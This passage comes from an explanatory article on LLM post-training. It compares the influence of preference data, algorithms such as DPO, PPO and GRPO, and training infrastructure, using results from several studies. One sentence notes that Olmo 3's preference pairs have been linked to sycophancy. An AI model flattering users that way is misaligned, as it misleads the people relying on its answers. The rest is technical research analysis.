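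Given the assumption about scaling, the post ranks data above algorithm only within preference optimisation, which it ranks above more SFT. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, said he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences and none on further demonstrations. Lambert agreed that the industry treats SFT as a starting point. The post relies on company reports and Lambert's own experience, neither of which directly compares the effects of data and algorithm.

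The history of DPO gives the view some support. The method came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of the course on RLHF that people needed until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work. The loss function stayed the same throughout. Data can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the settings include choices such as the learning rate.

Lambert does not always rank data first. An introduction in the Manning edition of the textbook says that data choices "matter as much as the algorithms". By June 2026 the recipes had also changed. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, a colleague at the Allen Institute for AI, described large-scale reinforcement learning as the centrepiece and DPO as disappearing from the leading recipes. Several developers now train separate specialist models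 in areas such as mathematics and coding. They then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on responses the general model has written itself.

Lambert attributes the decline of DPO to the data used for SFT. Training on the outputs of other companies' models leaves small flaws that DPO corrects, so a lab with a cleaner process has less to gain from it. Timbers suspected that fashion also played a part, since Nvidia had recently reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage. Lambert still found it remarkable how much a simple preference loss could do.

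### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison and colleagues set the terms of this debate. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already undergone SFT, on each of 14 preference datasets. The model's average score over eleven benchmarks was 56.8 before this training, 61.0 after training on the best dataset, and 51.5 after training on the worst. The best dataset improved truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, but factual knowledge scores barely changed with any of the 14, which fits the view that post-training adds little knowledge.

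More data was not necessarily better. HelpSteer has 9,270 pairs and HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, has 158,530, yet training on them gave averages of 58.0 and 58.1, respectively. The way responses were labelled made more difference. UltraFeedback, the best dataset, gives each response an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. When the researchers picked the chosen responses by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score, the result rose from 60.3 to 61.0.

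*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two algorithms on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Both algorithms used the same labelled pairs and prompts, but PPO also learned from text that the model wrote during training.

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
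| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by a statistically significant 0.7 points overall. But the best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points under either algorithm.

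An analysis of variance turns these differences into shares. Write $s_{da}$ for the average score with dataset $d$ and algorithm $a$, $\bar s_d$ for a dataset's mean over the two algorithms, and $\bar s$ for the mean of all ten scores, which is 58.06. The dataset's share of the variance is

$$\frac{2\sum_d (\bar s_d - \bar s)^2}{\sum_{d,a} (s_{da} - \bar s)^2} = \frac{43.1}{44.8} \approx 96\%$$

where the 2 is there because each dataset has two scores. The same calculation gives the algorithm 2.6%. The remaining 1% or so is interaction, which means that PPO's lead varies from one dataset to another.

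The 96% figure applies to these ten runs and would change with a different selection. The dataset's share is larger when the datasets differ more in quality, and these five include the best and the second worst of the 14. With only StackExchange and HH-RLHF, the share drops to about 80%. The choice of algorithms matters in the same way. DPO and PPO share an objective, so their similar results are not surprising. The training method would probably have accounted for more if the comparison had also included SFT on the chosen responses or runs with a much smaller β.

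### What the average hides

Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers compare chatbots' answers. Training on its 2023 data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 under DPO but only to 79.4 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. The data caused the drop, but using PPO instead of DPO roughly halved it. This may be because PPO updates the model on its own responses, most of which were already safe, while DPO trains directly on the responses that volunteers chose.

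PPO's entire average safety advantage of 2.3 points also comes from this one dataset. On the other four, the algorithms scored within a point of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on three.

With Nectar, a set of synthetic comparisons, the two algorithms had similar average scores, 58.4 and 58.7, but PPO scored 5.4 points higher in reasoning, 6.6 higher in coding and 8.0 lower in truthfulness. Users would notice differences this large, though they nearly cancel out in the average. If the variance calculation uses only coding scores, the dataset accounts for 43% of the variance, the algorithm for 37% and their interaction for 20%.

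### Reward models and prompts

Ivison and colleagues also varied PPO's reward model and prompts, which they ranked third and fourth in importance, after the data and the algorithm.

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" first tested reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, this raised the average on benchmarks that require long answers by 5.8 points, and with a 70-billion-parameter one, by 10.3. But better reward models did not reliably produce better assistants. Replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one in PPO training raised the assistant's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because its GSM8K score rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a mix of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the assistant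 trained against it did slightly worse than before.

Prompts helped when they matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion reward model, the assistant's score on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. A broader mix with extra mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall average for Tülu 2. For a model based on Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9, and reasoning dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. It was a single run, but it shows that the factor ranked last can matter far more than the choice between DPO and PPO when something goes wrong. (PPO also scored higher than DPO on Llama 3, 64.9 to 64.1, although a sentence in the paper states the opposite.)

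Some later accounts make the ranking look more precise than it is. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) contrast an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. The 8% is the best models' improvement over the starting model in truthfulness and instruction following, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics. These figures have different baselines and cover different skills, so their ratio means little. Raheja and Pochhi also cite the study as showing that DPO can match PPO if the data is good enough, but PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, and its lead was no larger on any other dataset.

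### Whether the gap or the chosen response matters more

If data matters most, developers need to know what makes a preference pair good. Two papers from 2025 reached different conclusions about this, although both started from the same model, Tülu 3 8B after SFT.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between the two responses in a preference pair can be enough for a model to learn from, even when the chosen response is worse than what the model would write itself.

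Their simplest experiment measured the number of bold headings per response. A small Llama model averaged 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Swapping the two responses brought the average to 1.1 instead, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. DPO had taught the model to use more or fewer headings depending on which response was preferred, and the model went far beyond any example in the data.

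This result is hard to explain by data alone. SFT and DPO used the same three-heading responses but pushed the model in opposite directions. DPO also had the rejected responses as extra data, but SFT could not have used them.

The idea also worked at a realistic scale. The developers of Tülu 3 built their preference data from the responses of strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced all the responses, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write the chosen ones and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion to write the rejected ones, with no judging. Training on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The trained model also scored well above the larger Qwen model, which had written its chosen responses and averaged only 57.5. Olmo 3's preference pairs,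 which other researchers have linked to sycophancy, use the same idea.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as the starting model's own and made little difference after that, whereas SFT kept benefiting from better responses. The two pairings that made the model worse both used the largest Qwen model's responses as chosen and another strong model's as rejected. In those runs DPO made both responses less likely, which its loss permits as long as the rejected one's probability falls more, so the model may have learned to avoid good answers.

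They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the perfect weights, so that 1 means no errors. One teacher, with $\alpha_c$, supplies the chosen labels. A weaker one, with $\alpha_r$, supplies the rejected labels, and the student starts at $\alpha_0$. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

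$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards errors the student already makes. Suppose the teachers are at 0.3 and 0.1 and the student is at 0.6, ahead of both. The first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so the student can still improve if $N$ is below about 0.21. In high dimensions the errors of unrelated classifiers have almost nothing in common, and $N$ is usually close to zero. Language models trained on similar web text may share more errors than that.

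In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead attribute most of the improvement to the chosen response. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt by quality, trained on different combinations, and evaluated the results mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model. When the chosen response was always the best one, making the rejected response as good as possible lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. In the strictest comparison, they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the quality gap by replacing the rejected ones, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

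Much of the conflict may come from differences in what each group measured. The better chosen responses that added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 added at most 3 points on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which count for more in Geng and colleagues' average. The results would also be compatible if the poorer chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments were below the starting model's level and even the small gaps between chosen and rejected responses were large enough. The papers grade responses on different scales, so comparing their numbers cannot confirm this.

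They do disagree about the ceiling. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones, yet the model trained on the two small Qwen models' responses did just that. Their own mathematics helps to explain how. They show that the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

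where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, assumed independent. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, and DPO simply imitates the chosen responses. But Pan and colleagues note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10. A response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected then gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, over one that is equally common in both. The same pairs can therefore lead to imitation or to something far more extreme, depending on a setting that belongs to the algorithm.

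### Curated mixtures

Many developers combine existing preference datasets rather than writing new pairs. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained eight models on each of five open datasets, using the same DPO settings. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks after SFT and between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. The best dataset was TuluDPO, the preference data from Tülu 3. A code-only dataset raised one coding score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered the score on a test of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

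They also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, its ranking differed from the label for 20 to 30% of the pairs. These labels may not all be mistakes, since even InstructGPT's trained contractors disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

The researchers used these checks to build a better mixture, called UltraMix. They first kept only pairs with clear prompts, suitable difficulty and labels that matched the reward model's scores. This left 170,000 pairs, which scored barely higher than TuluDPO (54.2 against 54.0). The filters had removed too many examples useful for following instructions. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding raised the average to 55.4, and adding 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.0. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and performed better on all eight models.

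Part of this gain may come from tuning to the tests, because the researchers chose the additions after seeing where the first mixture did badly and then reported results on the same benchmarks. The paper's title also goes beyond its evidence. Every run used DPO, so the study shows that the choice of pairs matters but not that it matters more than the algorithm.

### Changing the data and the method together

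Recent work pays more attention to how the data, the algorithm and the earlier training stages affect one another. *Research in the Wild*, a 2026 talk by Geng and Lambert, includes among its lessons from building Olmo 3 that a higher-scoring SFT model can be a worse starting point for DPO. The lower-scoring of two SFT models ended up far ahead after DPO. Apple had reported something similar in 2024, according to Lambert's post on Interconnects. Choosing SFT data by the score it produces before DPO can therefore be a mistake, and a comparison of preference datasets on one SFT model may not hold for another.

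Geng and Lambert also describe side effects that benchmark averages would miss. Some data led the model to introduce itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Other data improved its scores on hallucination tests but seemed to make it hallucinate more in use. They traced this to a bias in response length.

Pretraining data may matter in the same way. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a 2026 paper that models pretraining and post-training mathematically, finds that diverse and balanced pretraining data can give a model abilities that become visible only after post-training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) uses a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch so that the amount of mathematics it had seen was known, and compares three post-training pipelines at checkpoints during pretraining. This design can detect whether the best method depends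 on the data a model has already seen, which is not possible when every run starts from the same finished SFT model.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the choice of algorithm to matter more with some data than with other data. Raheja and Pochhi discuss a theorem about coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the responses a model might give. If $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset, coverage is good when

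$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \leq C$$

for some small number $C$. A response that makes up half of a model's output but only one in 1,000 responses in the data has a ratio of 500, and the data contains little information about it. To guarantee that it finds the best model, an offline method such as DPO needs this condition to hold for every model $\pi$ that training might produce. An online method such as PPO needs it only for the best one, because it generates and scores responses that the dataset lacks.

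PPO should therefore have its largest advantage when the pairs are narrow. Ivison and colleagues' results don't clearly show this. PPO's average lead was 1.2 points on Chatbot Arena, but it was also 1.2 on UltraFeedback, which they describe as diverse. The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and five datasets are too few to tell whether it predicts ordinary training results.

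## How much algorithms differ when data and code are held fixed

Ivison and colleagues compared two algorithms, but by 2026 developers could choose from dozens. A paper that introduces a new algorithm usually reports that it beats DPO or GRPO, but each paper uses its own choice of model, data and software. Any of these could explain the gain unless all the algorithms were tested with the same ones.

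### An early lesson from PPO

In early 2024, DPO models were doing well on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been trained using RLHF with a separate reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) traced part of this discrepancy to badly tuned PPO. After SFT, their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with five attempts at each. PPO with a small batch lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly followed the model in training raised it to 44.4%. All four PPO runs used the same problems and reward, yet the best score was about two and a half times the worst, so a method reported to beat PPO may have beaten only a poorly tuned version of it.

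Xu and colleagues also described a weakness in DPO that tuning may not fix. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The data contain a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained model gives these two responses with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, whatever the value of $a$. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although no annotator saw the third response. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because the penalty is infinite for any model that gives a response the reference model never gives.

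The example is artificial, because real language models give every response some probability, but DPO did fail badly on CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them, the PPO model 22.4%, and the DPO model none. The DPO model was trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, and ended up writing meaningless fragments of code.

### Twenty forms of DPO

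*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) widened the comparison with OXRL, a codebase that implements 51 post-training algorithms on the same infrastructure. Li ran only some of them: eight in the main comparison and 20 forms of DPO, with four methods in both groups. The roughly 240 runs trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using only GSM8K problems. They took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $700.

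The forms of DPO differ in their loss. SimPO, for example, drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length $|y|$, and adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen response should win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with plain DPO and five times with each of 19 alternatives. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K's test problems. None of the alternatives was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li compares this with an earlier controlled test of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which most variants also failed to beat the original.

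Li's results make a dramatically better form of DPO unlikely, but they could easily have missed one that is a few points better. The best alternative, ORPO, which builds a preference term into SFT, beat plain DPO by 4.1 points. That difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.013), but it did not meet Li's stricter threshold, which divided the usual 0.05 by the number of comparisons to avoid false alarms. The correction is sensible, but with only five runs per method it leaves little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. By a standard power calculation, a difference would need to be more than three standard deviations, or about seven points at plain DPO's level of variation, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

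SimPO's poor result may also have come from its settings. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the model reaches the margin only when the tokens of the chosen response are on average about 150 times as likely as those of the rejected one. Li did not tune the variants individually, reasoning that most practitioners would use default settings.

Li also found a bug that made the first results look more reliable than they were. Researchers repeat a run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, to see how much the score varies by chance. A component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, shuffles the data with a seed of zero unless the developer sets another, which OXRL did not do. Repeats of the same SFT or preference run were therefore identical. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. Their ranking stayed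 the same, but DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Other studies that use the same component may have the same problem. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 forms of DPO ended with identical losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the varying scores listed for each of them.

### A large spread on one task

The main comparison includes methods that differ more. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SGRPO is Li's name for a version of GRPO that computes its updates token by token. The table shows percentages of correct answers. The general tests are three benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. The strict check accepts an answer only in the expected format, while the flexible check also accepts one found elsewhere in the response.

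| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B, strict | MATH, 1.5B | General tests, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | – | 59.3 | 75.8 | – |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | 59.5 | – | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 59.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 59.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 59.0 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

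At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' scores differ by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 on the general tests. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly for the task the model is trained on.

A 19-point difference is large for a developer with a particular task in mind. SGRPO improved the starting model by 26.8 points and SimPO by 7.5. Including the other two versions of GRPO that Li tried, GSPO at 39.6% and CISPO at 5.2%, would widen the spread.

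The small differences elsewhere are also weaker evidence than they appear. On the general tests, every method left the model within 0.3 points of its starting score, so there was almost no effect to compare between algorithms. The ranking of the methods on MATH means little because, with 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Training on GSM8K alone may be too narrow to improve harder mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty, and the models improved on other mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. But the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gained little in coding and science and got worse at logic puzzles. This fits Li's finding that such training rarely helps in other subjects.

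Li's most surprising result is that SimPO, the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters, was the best at 7 billion. But when the answers are marked with the flexible check, DPO comes first at 7 billion and SimPO fourth of five. The 7-billion runs also predate the seeding fix, so each score in effect comes from a single run.

Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. To check whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with and without it and got similar scores. However, that model started at 10.7% on the strict check and 62.9% on the flexible one, so most of its correct answers were in the wrong format. Full training with SFT, DPO or SimPO then lowered the flexible score by 19 to 22 points. This comparison therefore can't show much about how LoRA affects reasoning.

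### Li's ranking of influences

Li summarises the study by ranking model size first, worth about 50 points, followed by the general type of training (about 10), online rather than offline learning (about 9) and the loss function (about 1).

The figure for model size includes differences that existed before Li trained the models. The smallest Qwen model already scored 19.6% on GSM8K and the largest 75.8%. Most of that gap comes from training by Qwen's developers, so it is not comparable with the effect of an algorithm.

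The one-point figure for the loss applies to DPO's closer relatives. It excludes SimPO's deficit of more than 11 points and doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, where SGRPO beat GSPO by 18 points. However, the GSPO score comes from an earlier checkpoint. The 9-point figure for online learning is SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, SGRPO was 1.5 points behind DPO, and Li did not run it on the two larger models.

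Li never varied data quality, so the ranking omits it and the study can't show whether data matters more than the algorithm. The training text also differed by method, with SFT using reference solutions, the preference methods using pairs of the model's own stored responses, and SGRPO using newly generated ones.

All the starting models had also been through Qwen's own instruction tuning, and earlier training of this kind may reduce the differences between algorithms. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on the mathematics of signal processing. Two newer algorithms gave steadier learning than GRPO when training started from a base model, but the gap was smaller when it started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

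### Speed and ceiling in ScaleRL

A ranking from short runs may not hold in long ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, studied this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours, over a thousand times Li's total. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

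$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. For the paper's own recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted values were $A$ = 0.61, $B$ = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours. At four times that compute, or about 10,000 GPU-hours, the model would therefore have made about 93% of its total gain.

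Two recipes can differ in how fast performance improves, in the ceiling it approaches, or in both. A short comparison can therefore favour a fast recipe that a slower one with a higher ceiling would later overtake. Khatri and colleagues found that the curriculum of problems, the method of averaging the loss over tokens, and the normalisation of advantages mostly affected speed. The loss type and the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the ceiling. Using 32-bit numbers in that layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

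The loss types differ in how they treat responses from a slightly outdated copy of the model. They all use the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the copy wrote it. DAPO, a modification of GRPO with a looser upper limit on this ratio, stops increasing a token's probability once the ratio passes the limit. CISPO caps the token's weight but still learns from the token, and GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response. CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO in these tests. CISPO also worked about equally well across a wide range of limits, while DAPO's ceiling depended on the exact limit. GSPO runs sometimes collapsed, and restarting them did not help on a larger model.

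CISPO is the preferred loss in ScaleRL but the one that failed almost completely in OXRL. The two studies define it differently and use very different limits. Li's runs hit their limit on 73 to 85% of tokens, which suggests the settings or the implementation caused the failure.

Khatri and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the finished recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version reached nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin they had estimated from repeated runs. Going back to DAPO lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly affected the ceiling. Higher precision, which had added nine points to the simpler recipe, made little difference here, though it still helped a larger model. Several of the components probably fix the same instability, so adding one makes a large difference only when the others are absent.

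The estimated ceiling depends on the formula used to fit the curve. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, an S-curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off, while a power law fitted to the same points gave 1.0. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that a curve with no ceiling also fits typical runs very well, because the plateau appears only late in training. It also reports that forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. Khatri and colleagues' main checks also went to about twice the fitted compute. Their first comparisons of loss types ran for only about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some setups became unstable beyond that, so those ceilings are less certain.

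Other factors changed the ceiling about as much as the algorithm did. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with the much larger Llama 4 Scout raised it from 0.61 to 0.71, and allowing longer responses instead raised it to 0.645.

Khatri and colleagues kept the training data fixed within each comparison, whereas *CUA-Gym* (2026) varied the amount of data and kept the algorithm, starting model and settings fixed. It trained an agent that operates a computer on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, and more tasks gave a higher ceiling. Tan and colleagues, however, found that reusing each mathematics problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones, as long as the number of updates stayed the same. Fresh tasks may matter more for agents, whose tasks vary more than mathematics problems do.

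*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (October 2026) reports a smaller comparison of the same three losses, GSPO, DAPO and CISPO, and finds only modest differences. When used to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended tasks, they produced scores within three points of each other on both benchmarks, with CISPO last. Adding the paper's own method, which changes the reward and gives the model extra guidance, improved the scores by 1.4 to 4.3 points.

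### A plain recipe against elaborate ones

If many techniques fix the same problem, a simple recipe might not need most of them. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned from larger models' reasoning. It used plain GRPO with a reward for correct answers, one stage of training and the same settings throughout. The only addition was DAPO's looser upper limit on updates.

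He and colleagues raised the first model's average over nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and used nine training stages with changing settings, reached 53.1% with about twice the compute. Starting from the second model, they reached 64.3%. QuestA, which gives the model partial solutions as hints, had reached 63.8%, also with about twice the compute.

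These comparisons do not isolate the algorithm. ProRL trained on a mixture of reasoning tasks, which may have put it at a disadvantage in a test of mathematics alone, and the averages differ only slightly. The results show that a simple recipe can be enough for small models, but not which techniques the other recipes could have left out.

Earlier training, which produced the starting models, made a larger difference than the choice between a plain reinforcement learning recipe and an elaborate one. The two models were 19 points apart before reinforcement learning and still more than 9 points apart after the same recipe.

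*JustRL* also reports two changes to its recipe that made the results worse. The plain recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. With a penalty for very long responses it reached only 50%, and with both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker it reached only 45%. In both cases the model's responses also became less varied. These changes altered the reward but not GRPO itself, and their effect was several times larger than the gap between the JustRL recipe and its more elaborate competitors.

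### Stored pairs or fresh responses

Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same software. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training. In online DPO, the current model wrote new ones at every step. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the model wrote the responses and was updated every 5, 10 or 100 steps. An answer checker or a reward model labelled the response pairs.

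| Training | MATH-500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh responses raised DPO's score by 5 points in mathematics and by 30 on the chat benchmark, without a change to the loss. Changing the loss from DPO to GRPO while keeping the responses fresh made almost no difference in mathematics and lowered the chat score by 8 points. In mathematics, generating responses with a copy of the model that was updated every 100 steps worked as well as updating the copy at every step.

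The opposite change, making PPO learn from stored responses, supports the same conclusion. PPO then performs about as well as offline DPO, according to earlier work summarised in *Humanline* (2025).

Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024. Their DPO model gave safe responses 71.8% of the time after training on stored pairs. Two rounds of training on new pairs, written by the latest model and labelled by a reward model, raised this to 99.7%, level with PPO. But its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's, and on programming problems repeated rounds of DPO still did worse than SFT. Training on fresh responses explains much of PPO's advantage in these experiments, but not all of it.

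The gap between algorithms also depends on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge whether computer programs are correct. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only by 6.7 at 14 billion. Larger models may be better at learning from stored responses, though the two methods also use different loss functions.

How much algorithms differ depends on whether the change is to the loss or from stored to fresh responses. Among the close relatives of DPO, a new loss has usually raised scores by a few points at most, and often by less than the chance variation between runs. Moving from stored to fresh responses has raised them by anywhere from a few points to 30. The choice between stored and fresh responses is also the part of an algorithm that most resembles a choice of data.

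## The view that training infrastructure decides the result

In theory, online methods such as GRPO learn from responses that the model being trained has just written. Large training runs only approximate this, because the software that generates the responses and the software that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Engineers call this difference training-inference mismatch. The argument from infrastructure is that if the mismatch can ruin a run, good data and a well-chosen algorithm are of little use without software that controls it.

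### Why the two programs disagree

A model generates a response one token at a time, but a trainer can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Developers therefore generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, compute updates with a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron, and then copy the new weights to the inference engine. Generating with the training software would avoid much of the mismatch but would be very slow. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Nvidia, cites an estimate that generation takes about 80% of the time even with a specialised engine.

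The two programs disagree even with the same weights, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) give an example in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, using a 4-bit format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. The two programs use different kernels (small GPU programs that do the arithmetic), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling.

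Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answering a competition problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by a blank line.

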